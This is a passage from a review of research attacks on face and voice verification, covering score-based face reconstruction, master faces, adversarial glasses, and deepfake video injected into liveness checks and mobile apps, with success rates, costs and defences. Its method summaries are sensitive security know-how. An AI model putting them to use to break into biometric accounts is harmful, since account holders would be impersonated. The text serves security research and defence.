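These rows aren't directly comparable because the first attacker has a stolen template, three rows report a similarity instead of a success rate, and the thresholds range from lenient to very strict. The number of queries also did not fall steadily over time, since the 20,000-query attack came two years after the 4,000-query one. A fairer comparison gives every method the same number of queries. When Kim and colleagues limited the 4,000-query attack to 100 queries, it succeeded about 1.2 per cent of the time at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000.

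Attacks using stolen templates have also improved. In *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) translate templates from an unknown model into the format of an existing large face generator. Biometric Update's *Alarming gains in face reconstruction from biometric templates made by researchers* gives success rates from 66.71 to 95.69 per cent, depending on the attacked model, when the translation step is trained on 10,000 pictures. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues found that the more accurate recognition models were also easier to attack. However, the attack requires a leaked template of the victim, which a live verifier doesn't normally reveal. In *Face Reconstruction from Partially Leaked Facial Embeddings*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) study an attacker who has only part of the template.

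### A hundred equations

In hill-climbing, the attacker uses each score to choose the next picture. In *Scores Tell Everything about Bob*, the attacker chooses all 100 face pictures beforehand and searches afterwards on their own computer.

Let y be the victim's unknown template and x₁ the template of the first chosen face. The score s₁ is approximately the inner product ⟨x₁, y⟩, which is a linear equation in the numbers that make up y. A hundred faces give a hundred equations. If the templates of the chosen faces form the rows of a matrix A, and s is the list of scores, the equations are

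Ay = s − ε,

where ε stands for the errors. There are 512 unknowns and only 100 equations, so many different templates fit. The attacker ignores ε and takes the shortest solution, ŷ = A⁺s, where A⁺ is the pseudoinverse of A.

A three-dimensional example shows why this can be enough. Suppose the victim's template is (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) and the two chosen faces lie exactly along the first two axes. The scores are then 0.6 and 0.64, and the shortest solution is (0.6, 0.64, 0). This estimate is missing the third number, but its cosine similarity to the true template is still 0.88.

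With 512 dimensions, the attacker sees a smaller share of the template. Kim and colleagues show in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* that if templates were spread evenly over the sphere, k scores in d dimensions would give a similarity of about √(k/d). For 100 scores, the similarity would be √(100/512), or 0.44, which passes a threshold of 0.34 but not one of 0.54. Passing the stricter threshold would take about 150 scores. Real faces are not spread evenly, though, and an attacker who picks the 100 faces well can do better.

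The attacker uses faces whose templates are almost at right angles to one another, because the faces should differ as much as possible. If two templates were nearly the same, their scores would be too, and the small difference between the scores would be mostly error, which solving the equations then magnifies. Finally, an inverse model, a network trained to turn the surrogate's templates back into pictures, produces a face from ŷ.

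The rows of A come from the surrogate and the scores come from the target, so the method depends on the assumption that well-trained face models share a similar geometry. One model's templates need only be approximately a rotated copy of the other's. The researchers checked this on several open models and found that it roughly holds. This seems plausible, since developers train all these models to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people far apart.

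Choosing every face in advance also makes the attack harder to notice. The pictures in a hill-climbing attack resemble one another and improve step by step, and a service can look for that pattern.

### What the weights would add

The 2024 attack worked at moderate thresholds but failed at strict ones. To find out why, Kim and colleagues removed its sources of error one at a time. They used Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard collection of 13,233 pictures, and measured how similar the result was to the victim's face.

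The ordinary black-box attack reached a mean similarity of 0.33, and only about 0.2 per cent of the faces passed the threshold for a false match rate of one in a million. The mean rose to 0.46 when the surrogate was the target model itself, and to 0.53 when the inverse model was also assumed to lose nothing in turning a template into a picture. With the best possible choice of 100 directions, the mean reached 0.64 and more than 97 per cent of the faces passed.

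White-box knowledge raised the similarity score by about 0.13. The strict thresholds of these models lie between 0.52 and 0.55, and an attacker who had the weights but changed nothing else would still fail against most victims. The weights show how the model turns faces into templates but not where a particular customer's template lies, so the attacker still has to learn that from the scores. The other two improvements together add 0.18, and the attacker can work on both without access to the target.

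*Breaking High Confidence* addresses the three errors. To reduce the disagreement between the models, the attacker has the target service compare the 100 chosen faces with one another and uses the results to correct the equations. To choose the faces, the attacker uses the directions in which a large collection of templates varies most. The attacker also uses a better inverse model.

The correction requires 4,950 comparisons, one for every pair among the 100 faces. None of them involves the victim, and the attacker can reuse the results for every later victim, so Kim and colleagues do not count them in the budget of 100. They calculate that the fees for attacking Amazon's service come to about 20 US cents for the first victim and 10 cents for each further one. But the attacker needs an account with the same service that the target uses, or some other way to compare faces of their choosing.

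### Results at strict thresholds

Amazon Rekognition's face comparison service returns a confidence from 0 to 100. The default threshold is 80, and Amazon recommends 99 for police work. The table gives the percentage of LFW victims for whom the service accepted the reconstructed face. Every reconstruction used 100 scores per victim.

| Version of the attack | Threshold 80 | Threshold 90 | Threshold 99 |
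|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 attack, repeated in 2026 | 21.13 | 9.27 | 0.33 |
| With the correction | 70.89 | 48.98 | 2.83 |
| With better chosen faces | 99.60 | 97.37 | 46.68 |
| With both | 99.67 | 98.20 | 56.10 |
| With both and the new inverse model | 99.90 | 99.83 | 92.80 |

Most of the gain at threshold 99 comes from the choice of faces and the inverse model, while the correction alone adds very little. On two other collections, the complete attack reached success rates of 95.24 and 96.87 per cent. At thresholds 80 and 90, 60 scores were enough to succeed against nearly every victim. At 99, the success rate stayed low until about 50 scores and then rose steeply.

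Amazon does not publish how it calculates the confidence, so outsiders cannot tell which false match rate a threshold of 99 corresponds to. Kim and colleagues could set the threshold themselves for open models. At an estimated false match rate of one in a million, the attack succeeded against 32.63 per cent of LFW victims on the model least like the surrogate, and against about 85 and 89.27 per cent on the other two.

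When Kim and colleagues attacked the surrogate itself, the white-box case, the rate was 76.83 per cent, lower than in two of the three black-box attacks. They traced this to the shape of the template space. In the models targeted by those two attacks, the victims' templates lie closer to the 100 directions that the attacker measures, which more than makes up for the mismatch between the models. The usual rule that more knowledge makes an attack stronger does not hold here because the method makes so little use of the weights.

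The attack success rates for open models may be too low. On the least similar model, the threshold rises from 0.25 at a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 to 0.30 at 1 in 100,000, then to 0.52 at 1 in a million. Over that last step, the attack's success rate falls from 99.63 to 32.63 per cent. To estimate the strictest threshold, the researchers repeatedly drew 4,096 people from a public collection and compared one picture of each, which gives about 8.4 million pairs per draw. A false match rate of 1 in a million therefore corresponds to only about eight pairs. If some fifty of the 10,572 people in the collection appeared under two names, pairs showing the same person but counted as different people could alone set the threshold. The researchers also consider their estimates probably conservative, but for a different reason.

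This threshold would also be hard for an operator to use in practice. On AgeDB, a collection where the two pictures of a person can be many years apart, the same model accepted only 32.03 per cent of genuine pairs but 50.33 per cent of the attacker's faces. The attacker's faces were accepted more often because they imitate the template of the enrolled picture itself, while a genuine user appears with an older face, different light and another expression.

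People see little resemblance between the reconstructed faces and the victims. An employee who compared the two pictures would probably notice the mismatch, so the results apply to fully automatic decisions.

### Faces with a chosen appearance

In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, the attacker wants a face that matches a particular person but visibly differs from them, for instance in gender. Kim and colleagues argue that the templates of faces with a common attribute contain a smaller sphere within the sphere of all templates. The attacker uses scores to find the point on the smaller sphere nearest to the target's template, then turns that point into a picture. An attempt counts as a success only if the service accepts the match and a classifier finds the chosen attribute.

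With 100 similarity scores, the best version of the attack for gender succeeded in 86 to 94 per cent of cases at Amazon's default threshold and in 5 to 14 per cent at a threshold of 99. On a third dataset, with race as the attribute, the attack succeeded in 41 per cent of cases at a threshold of 99.

The paper also tested an attacker who has a photograph of the target but gets no scores, and who therefore calculates everything on the surrogate and hopes that the result works on the attacked system. For male faces matched to women in LFW, the success rate at the default threshold was 48 per cent without scores and 91 per cent with them. At threshold 99, the attack was slightly more successful without scores, at 7.06 per cent against 5.95 per cent. On FairFace, a collection balanced by race and gender, the attack without scores almost never worked. Scores evidently help a great deal at moderate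 thresholds, but in this version of the method the success rate at strict thresholds stayed low even with them.

The researchers also registered such pictures as profile photographs on dating apps and passed the apps' live face checks. They showed their own faces to the camera, so the liveness checks were performed on a real person. This attack gives a real user a false appearance but does not open someone else's account.

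### Speaker verification

Kim and colleagues tested only faces, but they expect their method to extend to voices because developers train speaker models much as they train face models. The best-known score-based attack on voices, presented in *Who is Real Bob?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), works by trial and error. The attacker adds a faint disturbance to a recording of another speaker, submits many slightly different versions, and uses their scores to estimate which change would bring the recording closer to the victim's voice. The method also estimates the acceptance threshold, which the attacker does not know.

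The attack succeeded in 99 per cent of cases on open-source and commercial systems, and it also worked when the researchers played the recordings through the air. Like the reconstructed faces, the recordings passed verification without resembling the victim, and listeners mostly still heard the original speaker. Voice cloning differs in that the attacker needs a sample of the victim's speech but no scores.

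A follow-up paper, *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (Zesheng Chen, 2023), looks for traces of the disturbance with a detector that measures the energy in a recording's high frequencies. The detector made almost no errors against this attack on two older types of speaker model. The paper also considers attackers who know about the detector and adapt to it, which makes the problem harder.

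### Liveness, accounts and hidden scores

The 100-query reconstruction experiments sent still pictures straight to a comparison service or model, without a liveness check. Kim and colleagues regard liveness as a separate problem and suggest that an attacker could combine the reconstructed faces with existing methods of deceiving the camera. Their inverse model produces pictures of only 128 by 128 pixels, though these passed Amazon's face detector. If a liveness check asked for a turn of the head, the attacker would have to animate such a picture convincingly, which nobody in these studies tried.

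The reconstruction tests did not break into anyone's account either. The researchers chose the target pictures themselves and could compare them as often as they liked. A bank that blocks an account after five failures would stop the attack long before the hundredth score, unless the attacker could get scores against the victim's picture somewhere that does not count failed logins. A reconstructed face can also stop working when the operator changes models. Jung, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Face Reconstruction Transfer Attack as Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, designed their attack to produce faces that still match on models the attacker has never seen.

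The simplest defence is to hide the scores, since without them the attacker has no equations to solve. Kim and colleagues object that insiders, such as app developers, may still see the scores. Whether outside attackers can see them in practice is a separate dispute.

Another defence is to change the model so that its geometry no longer matches the surrogate's. The group trained a prototype from scratch to work with a higher threshold, and the newest attack succeeded against it only 0.13 per cent of the time at a false match rate of one in a million. A model trained to spread its templates more evenly reduced the attack's success rate to 41.33 per cent. But both tests used the original surrogate. An attacker who learned how the operator had trained the new model could train a surrogate the same way, which might remove some of the protection.

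## Experiments with accept-or-reject answers only

Paik and Hwang study an attacker who gets 5 to 30 tries and sees only "accept" or "reject". An attacker faces these limits if the operator hides the scores and blocks an account after a few failures. Because a rejection reveals almost nothing, the attacker has to choose the pictures in advance. An attacker without a photograph of the victim can look for faces that match as many people as possible, while one who has a photograph can use a surrogate model to tailor a picture to the victim, hoping that it also works on the target system.

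### Master faces

A master face is a picture that a face model matches with unusually many people. *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues, 2021) explains why such pictures exist. Training spreads people's templates only approximately evenly over the template space, so some areas are more crowded. A picture whose template lies in a crowded area is within the match threshold of many people.

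The group first described how to find such pictures in *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020). A face generator turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. The attacker's program generates a batch of faces, compares each with everyone in a photo collection, varies the lists that produced the best-scoring faces, and repeats the process. An ordinary computer can produce a master face this way in less than a day. In the 2021 experiments, six of the eight resulting faces were boys or elderly men. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the small number of young and old people in the training data, which leaves the models poor at telling people in those age groups apart.

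The method attracted attention when Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf reported in *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021) that nine faces together matched 40 to 60 per cent of the 5,749 people in LFW. They searched for the faces one at a time, removing the people each face matched before searching for the next. Two of the three models they tested ran at a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000, at which nine ordinary faces would match at most 0.9 per cent of people. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reported higher coverage with nine pictures that all look like one person of the attacker's choice.

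### Why the early master faces failed on newer models

Master faces can match people whose images were not used in the search. *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks* (Friedlander, Shmelkin and Wolf, 2022) used 4,038 of the people in LFW for the search and the other 1,711 for testing. A single face matched 17 to 22 per cent of the test group, depending on the model.

Master faces do much worse on a different model from the one used to make them. In *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks*, Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues (2022) tested both groups' published master faces on six newer models. At a false match rate of 0.1 per cent, the master faces matched between 0 and 0.21 per cent of the pictures on average, and their scores had almost the same distribution as those of ordinary impostors. The same happened on LFW, although both groups had used large parts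 of that collection to make their master faces.

Nguyen and colleagues had seen the same weakness in their own results. They counted an attack as successful if the target accepted the master face more often than it accepted ordinary impostors. Of the attacks, 9 of 12 succeeded when the attacker had the target model and had searched on the same collection of people, compared with 1 of 48 when the model's architecture, its training data and the people were all different.

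This leaves open whether newer models have crowded areas at all. Terhörst and colleagues argue that an ideal model would have none worth exploiting. They calculated how many clearly distinct people fit on the sphere of templates and how many of them one master face could match. As the number of dimensions grows, the number of people who fit rises exponentially, while the number one face can match rises only polynomially, so the share it can match becomes negligible. They solved the problem for 3 to 10 dimensions, extrapolated to 512, and recommend using the result only as a rough guide. The calculation also assumes perfect separation between people, which real models do not achieve.

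Friedlander and colleagues' results suggest that the crowded areas still exist. They used three of the newer models to make new master faces for those same models. Nine faces matched 6.4 to 8.6 per cent of LFW at a false match rate of about 1 in 1,000, seven to ten times the 0.9 per cent expected by chance, but the search and the test used the same people. They also tested on people who had not been part of the search, from a more racially diverse collection, at false match rates of 0.3 to 0.4 per cent. Nine faces matched 6 to 15 per cent of these people, roughly two to four times the share expected by chance. Master faces would therefore still help an attacker who had a copy of the target model, which a black-box attacker does not have.

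### Choosing faces that cover the most people

In *Casting the Net!*, Paik and Hwang get around this with scores that the attacker buys from the commercial service behind the target. The attacker learns how the service arranges faces, chooses the best points in that arrangement, and makes a picture for each point.

The second step is easiest to explain first. Suppose the attacker has Q tries and the victim's unknown template is t. The attacker wants points z₁, …, z_Q on the sphere that maximise

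Pr(⟨zᵢ, t⟩ > τ for at least one i).

Nobody has a formula for how the templates of all possible victims are distributed, so the attacker counts matches in a sample of people. Paik and Hwang used one public picture of each of 93,431 people and looked for the Q points that together match the most people.

Computer scientists call this a maximum coverage problem. Solving it exactly is impractical for large collections, but a simple greedy method, which at each step takes the point that adds the most new people, comes close. Suppose one point matches 50 people, a second matches 45, including 40 of the same people, and a third matches 20 people outside both groups. The greedy method takes the first point and then the third, which adds 20 people where the second would add 5, so the two tries cover 70 people instead of 55. The method always covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the number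 of people that the best selection from the same candidates would cover. Paik and Hwang get their candidates by sorting the 93,431 templates into clusters, ten for every try, and using the cluster centres.

Earlier researchers searched among the faces that a generator could produce. Paik and Hwang search among templates, which lets them use the geometry of the sphere, and generate the image afterwards.

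### Why an unknown rotation does not matter

The service returns scores rather than templates, but an attacker can use the scores between pictures to work out where their templates lie relative to one another. In the same way, one can map a group of towns from the distances between them without knowing which way is north.

The attacker picks k faces and gets the score for every pair. If the unknown templates of these faces are the columns of a matrix A, the table of scores is

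S = AᵀA.

Standard linear algebra gives a matrix L with LᵀL = S. This L is not A itself, but it must equal RA for some rotation R, which may include a mirror reflection. The attacker does not know R. To place another picture with template z on the same map, the attacker gets its scores against the k faces, which form the row zᵀA, and calculates

zᵀA L⁻¹ = (Rz)ᵀ.

This is the template of the new picture, turned by the same R as all the others.

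Applying the same rotation R to two vectors doesn't change their lengths or the angle between them, so ⟨Rx, Ry⟩ = ⟨x, y⟩. A rotated point therefore matches the same people on the rotated map as the original point does on the original map. When the attacker solves the coverage problem on the rotated map, the solution is the correct set of points rotated by R.

The attacker still needs a picture for each point. Points and pictures are on the same map, so the attacker can calculate the score between a chosen point and any picture, as if the point were an enrolled person. The attacker can then produce the picture with the method for reconstructing a face from 100 scores, this time without comparing anything with a victim's enrolled face.

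For Amazon's service, the attacker first has to convert the confidence values into cosine similarities with an approximate formula. Amazon does not publish the number of dimensions in its templates. Paik and Hwang used k = 200, which gives a flattened version of the map if the templates have more than 200 dimensions.

Amazon charges 0.1 US cents per call and lets a customer compare one picture with up to 4,096 others in a single call. With k = 200, the attack takes about 98,000 calls, which cost just under 100 dollars. About 95 per cent of this is for uploading the pictures. The attacker pays once and can use the map for any number of victims.

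### Results with 5 to 30 tries

Paik and Hwang tested the attack on Amazon's service and three open models. The table shows the percentage of targets matched by at least one picture for Amazon and one of the open models, ElasticFace. The targets are 10,572 people from the CASIA-WebFace collection.

| Tries | False match rate | ElasticFace, random faces | ElasticFace, master faces | Amazon, random faces | Amazon, master faces |
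|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.514 | 2.936 | 0.558 | 1.764 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.055 | 0.445 | 0.055 | 0.158 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.014 |
| 30 | 1 in 1,000 | 3.042 | 12.52 | 3.290 | 7.441 |
| 30 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.331 | 2.197 | 0.332 | 1.039 |
| 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.062 | 0.285 | 0.045 | 0.153 |

The master faces outperformed random faces in every setting Paik and Hwang tried, by a factor of 1.63 to 9.5. On Amazon's service, the factor was at most 6.57. They attribute this smaller advantage to the conversion from confidence to similarity, and they also skipped a final refinement of the images for that service to save money.

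The record factor of 9.5 comes from ElasticFace on LFW, with 5 tries at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000. The share of matches rose from 0.008 per cent with random faces to 0.076 per cent with the attack. The LFW results move in steps of about 0.013 percentage points, which implies some 7,700 target pictures. The attack therefore matched about six pictures, compared with an average of less than one for random faces. On CASIA-WebFace, the same attack on the same model achieved a factor of 4. The attack's advantage over random faces is well supported, because it appears on four systems and two collections, but 9.5 is not a reliable estimate of its size.

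Paik and Hwang also report which coverage search settings gave the best results. A real attacker could not see those results and would have to tune the search on other faces, so the attack might do slightly worse in practice.

At strict thresholds, an attacker who targets one particular account will almost certainly fail. Thirty random tries at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 have an expected success rate of 0.03 per cent, and multiplying this by 9.5 gives 0.285 per cent. The highest rate Paik and Hwang measured in this setting was 0.309 per cent, or about one person in 320, on the open model ArcFace. They measured 0.153 per cent, or about one in 650, on Amazon's service. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, however, thirty master faces match one person in eight on ElasticFace.

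Amazon's default threshold is a confidence of 80, which is stricter than any of these settings. On the researchers' pictures, a false match rate of 1 in 100,000 corresponded to a confidence of about 69. A bank that kept the default would face a lower risk than the last row of the table shows, but Paik and Hwang did not measure how much lower.

The master faces made for Amazon's service look like white men, but they also match women and people who are not white. The researchers attribute this to the reconstruction method, which starts from a collection of web photographs in which white men are probably over-represented.

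### What buying the same service adds

To measure how much the scores contribute, Paik and Hwang also made master faces on a surrogate and tried them on the other systems without obtaining any scores. The next table gives the percentage of people in CASIA-WebFace matched within thirty tries.

| Target and false match rate | Random faces | Faces made on a surrogate | Faces made with the target's scores |
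|---|---|---|---|
| ElasticFace, 1 in 10,000 | 0.331 | 1.639 | 2.197 |
| ElasticFace, 1 in 100,000 | 0.062 | 0.284 | 0.285 |
| Amazon, 1 in 10,000 | 0.332 | 0.568 | 1.039 |
| Amazon, 1 in 100,000 | 0.045 | 0.057 | 0.153 |

On ElasticFace, the surrogate alone gave most of the advantage, and nearly all of it at the stricter threshold. This conflicts with the earlier conclusion that master faces do not transfer to other modern models. The surrogate and ElasticFace share a network architecture, which may help, though their training methods and data differ. On Amazon's service, the surrogate's faces were only slightly better than random ones at the stricter threshold, and most of the gain came from the bought scores. With five tries, the surrogate's faces sometimes did worse than random ones.

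An operator's supplier could interfere with this attack by adding random noise to the scores it sells. Paik and Hwang proposed this defence but did not test it. Their weaker results on Amazon's service, where the attacker has only approximate similarities, suggest that the noise would help.

### One account or many

The advantage of master faces matters more to an attacker who does not care whose account opens. Assuming independence and thirty tries per account, the figures for Amazon at 1 in 100,000 imply that an attacker would need to try about 1,500 accounts with random faces for an even chance of at least one match, but only about 450 with master faces. Over 10,000 accounts, the attacker could expect about 15 matches with master faces, compared with 4 or 5 with random faces.

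An attacker with many accounts to choose from does better with fewer tries on each. The greedy method puts the most productive faces first, so later tries add less. On ElasticFace at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 300 submissions bring an expected 1.8 matches if the attacker sends the best five faces to 60 accounts, but only 1.3 if the attacker sends thirty faces to 10 accounts. Five tries are also less likely to trigger a block. However, an operator who compares submissions across accounts could easily spot the same five faces under dozens of names.

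Paik and Hwang calculate the chance of at least one match for identification systems, such as a camera at an office door that compares each face with everyone enrolled. Suppose the owner wants an attacker with thirty pictures to have at most a 1 per cent chance of getting in. At Amazon's measured rates for 1 in 100,000, the system could hold 22 people if the attacker uses random faces, but only 6 with master faces. An identification system therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a verifier.

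### From a surrogate to an unknown model

An attacker who has a photograph of the victim can target that person directly. Much of the research on such attacks uses adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly so that a model misjudges them. *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks* (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026) defines transferability as the ability of an altered sample to influence models other than those used to make it.

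*Biometric Backdoors*, by Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, directly compares attacks on known and unknown models. It studies verifiers that add each newly accepted picture to the template, as some phones do. The attacker has one photograph of the victim and wears glasses with a coloured pattern on the frame. The first pattern makes the model mistake the attacker for the victim, so the verifier accepts the picture. Adding it moves the template a little towards the attacker's real face. The attacker needs less disguise with each further pair of glasses, until the verifier accepts the attacker with no disguise. If the verifier rejects a pair, the attacker tries a pattern that looks more like the victim to the model.

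Lovisotto and colleagues call each of these submissions an "injection", meaning that a sample enters the template. But the attacker shows their face to the real camera, so this is a presentation attack. The researchers point out that someone who could bypass the camera would hardly need this attack, since a picture of the victim would already match.

The experiments covered 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims. An attack counted as successful if the verifier accepted more than half of the attacker's ordinary pictures by the tenth attempt. The table gives the success rates in per cent for the simplest of three classifiers, which compares a new picture with the average of the stored ones. "FaceNet B" has the same architecture as FaceNet but different training data.

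| Model used to design the glasses | Attack on FaceNet | Attack on FaceNet B | Attack on ResNet-50 | Attack on VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 77 | 22 | 12 | 9 |
| FaceNet B | 9 | 85 | 11 | 9 |
| ResNet-50 | 13 | 23 | 97 | 13 |
| VGG16 | 5 | 11 | 14 | 85 |

Across all three classifiers, attackers who knew the network succeeded in 77 to 100 per cent of cases. Those who used a surrogate succeeded in 5 to 30 per cent, averaging about 14 per cent. Using a surrogate with the target's architecture helped little. Glasses designed on FaceNet B worked against FaceNet less often than glasses designed on ResNet-50, which shares FaceNet's training data but not its architecture.

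Most attacks with a surrogate failed because they never got a first match on the unfamiliar target model. For 85 per cent of the pairs, the glasses never produced a picture that the target accepted. Only 2 per cent failed because ten accepted pictures were not enough.

Even the lower figures come from conditions that favour the attacker. The attacker chose which pair of glasses to try using a rule of thumb, which was fitted by running the attack against the target system on ten other pairs of people, with no penalty for failures. The thresholds were lenient, with equal error rates of 0.9 to 3 per cent for the main models. The researchers added the glasses to existing photographs digitally, so nobody had to print and wear them.

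A verifier that always compares the customer with the same passport photograph has no changing template to poison. For systems that update their templates, Lovisotto and colleagues propose checking whether successive pictures all move the template in the same direction. By the second stored picture, this check had caught more than 99 per cent of attacks, but at the same setting it also flagged roughly 5 to 8 per cent of legitimate updates, depending on the model.

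### Adversarial examples from yes-or-no answers

Some attacks build an adversarial example from the target's decisions alone, without a surrogate model. The attacker typically starts with a picture that the system accepts as the victim, such as a real photograph of them, and gradually changes it into a picture of somebody else while the system keeps accepting it. Near the boundary between "accept" and "reject", both answers are about equally likely, so each answer gives the attacker close to one bit of information.

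Locating the boundary between acceptance and rejection on a straight line between two pictures takes about ten answers for a precision of one part in a thousand. Finding which direction to move next takes many more, because a picture has thousands of pixels. *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2019) reduces the number by searching in fewer dimensions and favouring directions that have worked before, and describes a successful attack on a real-world face recognition system. Byun, Go and Kim (2021), in *Geometrically Adaptive Dictionary Attack on Face Recognition*, found that earlier methods wasted queries on the background of the picture. They restrict the changes to the surface of the face, so that the attacker can reuse a pattern found on one face for the next. They also describe a way around defences that look for long series of similar queries.

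These attacks still use far more queries than a login allows. For general image classifiers, *Simple and Efficient Hard Label Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes apparently the first such method designed for fewer than 1,000 queries. That limit is more than thirty times the largest budget that Paik and Hwang allow.

The attack also has an odd starting point for breaking into an account, because an attacker whose first picture is accepted has already passed the comparison. The attack makes more sense for someone who wants a picture that matches one person but looks like another, for example to satisfy both a machine and a human reviewer. Paik and Hwang note that many of these attacks assume the attacker can choose which picture is enrolled. The attacker can then make the queries on their own account.

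### Transfer results from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers report that adversarial images can fool models they weren't designed on, but few measure impersonation, which an account thief would need. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, Kaznacheev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) designed a grey forehead patch using about 10,000 similarity scores from one model, and it also fooled a second model that they had not queried. The patch stops the model from recognising its wearer. This is easier than impersonation because any template far enough from the wearer's own will do, whereas an impersonator must produce one close to a particular person's template.

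Kim and colleagues studied an attacker who targets a particular person. They used scores from one open model to make faces with a chosen appearance, and found that these faces also worked on another model.

In *Adv-TGD* (2026), the attacker uses three surrogate models at once to make one face pass as another, then tries the result on a fourth model. The unaltered pictures already passed as the target at rates of 0.8 to 13.6 per cent, with an average of 4.31 per cent. A verifier with a false match rate of 1 in 10,000 would accept about 0.01 per cent. An attack tested at such lenient thresholds may fail at the stricter ones used in banking.

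*Flux-Guard* (2026) tests a method for protecting privacy by altering photographs so that face recognition mistakes the person for someone else. Two commercial services, Face++ and Aliyun, gave the altered photographs high average confidence scores. These averages do not show how many photographs would have passed a given threshold, so they cannot be converted into an attack success rate.

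## Tests of working apps and commercial services

Most of the experiments so far sent pictures or templates straight to a matching model. In the early 2020s, three groups of researchers tested working products without knowing the models inside them. All three gave the attacker a photograph of the victim, which makes the match easy, so their results mostly concern the liveness check and the path from the camera to the server. The results are also dated, since suppliers have changed their products and video generators have improved.

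### Synthetic video against liveness services

In *Seeing is Living?* (2022), Li, Wang and colleagues tested the liveness checks that six Chinese cloud companies, unnamed in the paper, sell to app developers. The researchers paid for access, as any developer could. They used six published methods to turn one photograph of each victim, from a public collection, into a fake picture or video. Some of these methods swap faces, while others animate the photograph with another person's movements.

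A fake counted as successful if it passed the liveness check, the deepfake detector (where the service had one) and the comparison with a second photo of the victim. The table gives results for the most successful methods.

| What the service asks for | Services tested | Share of fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A single picture | 5 | Over 95 per cent at two services, 78 and 56 per cent at two others |
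| A silent video | 5 | Over 40 per cent at every service, over 90 per cent at one |
| A video of the user reading out digits | 4 | Over 60 per cent at one service, about 60 per cent at another |
| A video of requested movements | 2 | Up to 80 per cent at one service |

In one comparison at two of the services, between 93 and 100 per cent of the fake videos passed the face match with the victim. The same services accepted at most 4.9 per cent of presentation attacks, for which the researchers submitted recordings of photographs and screens held up to a camera.

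Asking users to say random digits or make random movements is meant to stop an attacker from preparing a video in advance. It added little protection in these tests, because most services checked the speech and the face separately. One supplier claimed that its service compared the lips with the digits, but the service accepted a video in which the lips didn't move. Another service did compare them and rejected every fake until the researchers recorded matching mouth movements, after which about 60 per cent passed. Longer sequences of movements didn't help either. At one service, about 80 per cent of attacks succeeded whether it asked for one movement or four.

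One company's deepfake detector accepted only 37 per cent of genuine videos but about 60 per cent of the videos made with the best face-swapping method. The genuine videos came from a research collection, not the company's own app, so the detector may accept real customers' videos more often.

### Which attempts counted

For the single-picture test, Li and colleagues used only photographs that the service had already rejected, usually because of the lighting or the pose. They then put each face into somebody else's picture that had passed. This leaves out the easiest victims. The service with the 78 per cent success rate accepted 68 per cent of ordinary photographs without any changes. An attacker who first submits the photograph itself, and swaps the face only after a rejection, could expect to succeed in about

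0.68 + 0.32 × 0.78 ≈ 0.93,

or 93 per cent of cases.

The same selection also undermines the paper's observation that fakes passed more often than legitimate pictures (78 against 68 per cent). Each fake took its lighting and pose from a picture known to pass, an advantage the legitimate pictures did not have.

For silent video, the researchers combined each of 40 photographs with five recordings, and the success rate is the share of videos that succeeded, not the share of victims. An attacker with five tries per victim would probably succeed against a larger share of victims.

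Li and colleagues could not complete their test of a third company's movement-based check because the service returned an error for their videos, which customer support attributed to a video encoding problem. The last row of the table therefore covers only two of the three services. The error does not show whether the third was secure.

These attackers also saw more than an app's user would, because the services reported the results of the liveness check and the deepfake detector separately, which tells an attacker what to improve. Li and colleagues used a similar advantage in a two-stage attack that first reworked the photograph to pass the single-picture check and then animated it. Together with a change in how they trained the generator, this raised the success rate from 22 to 92 per cent at one company and from 5 to 20 per cent at another. The paper's abstract describes this as an improvement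 of "up to 70%", meaning 70 percentage points.

### From the service to the app

Sending a file to a paid service doesn't test whether an attacker could get it into an app's data flow, so Li and colleagues also attacked apps on devices they controlled, replacing the camera's video with their own. They began with demonstration apps from four suppliers and used five victims for each. An app counted as beaten if at least four of the five attempts succeeded, so one that accepted three fakes would have counted as secure.

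Three of the four apps failed this test. The fourth, which checked whether the video was continuous, narrowly passed. With specially recorded movements, the researchers lowered its confidence that the video was fake from 0.99 to about 0.5, the threshold for rejection.

The researchers then tested four apps with real customers, run by an airline, an insurer, a financial company and a city government. Five volunteers opened accounts and let the team attack those accounts. The attack worked on all four apps, which each had between 15 million and 330 million users or downloads. The paper doesn't report a success rate per attempt for these apps, so an attacker might need several tries, and a real bank might block the account before one succeeded.

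Services from outside China were also vulnerable. Li and colleagues attacked them directly, with success rates of 84 per cent against a German company's silent check, 90 per cent against a French company's picture check and 52 per cent against a Korean one. When the German service also required movements, the rate was 82 per cent. The German company had passed formal tests for presentation attacks, but those tests do not cover injected video.

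The suppliers confirmed the findings, and one announced that it had joined a project on deepfake detection.

### Avoiding the liveness model

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023), Zhang, Ye and colleagues looked for ways around the liveness model. They collected 43,422 Android apps in May 2021 and found 2,213 that recorded the face on the phone and verified it on a server. About 95 per cent of these used at least one of 14 popular libraries of ready-made code.

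Zhang and colleagues defined four properties that a secure product needs:

- Reliable environment: nobody has tampered with the app, its data or its models on the phone.
- Camera security: the face data come directly from the physical camera.
- Reliable liveness: the phone and the server can both tell a live person from a fake.
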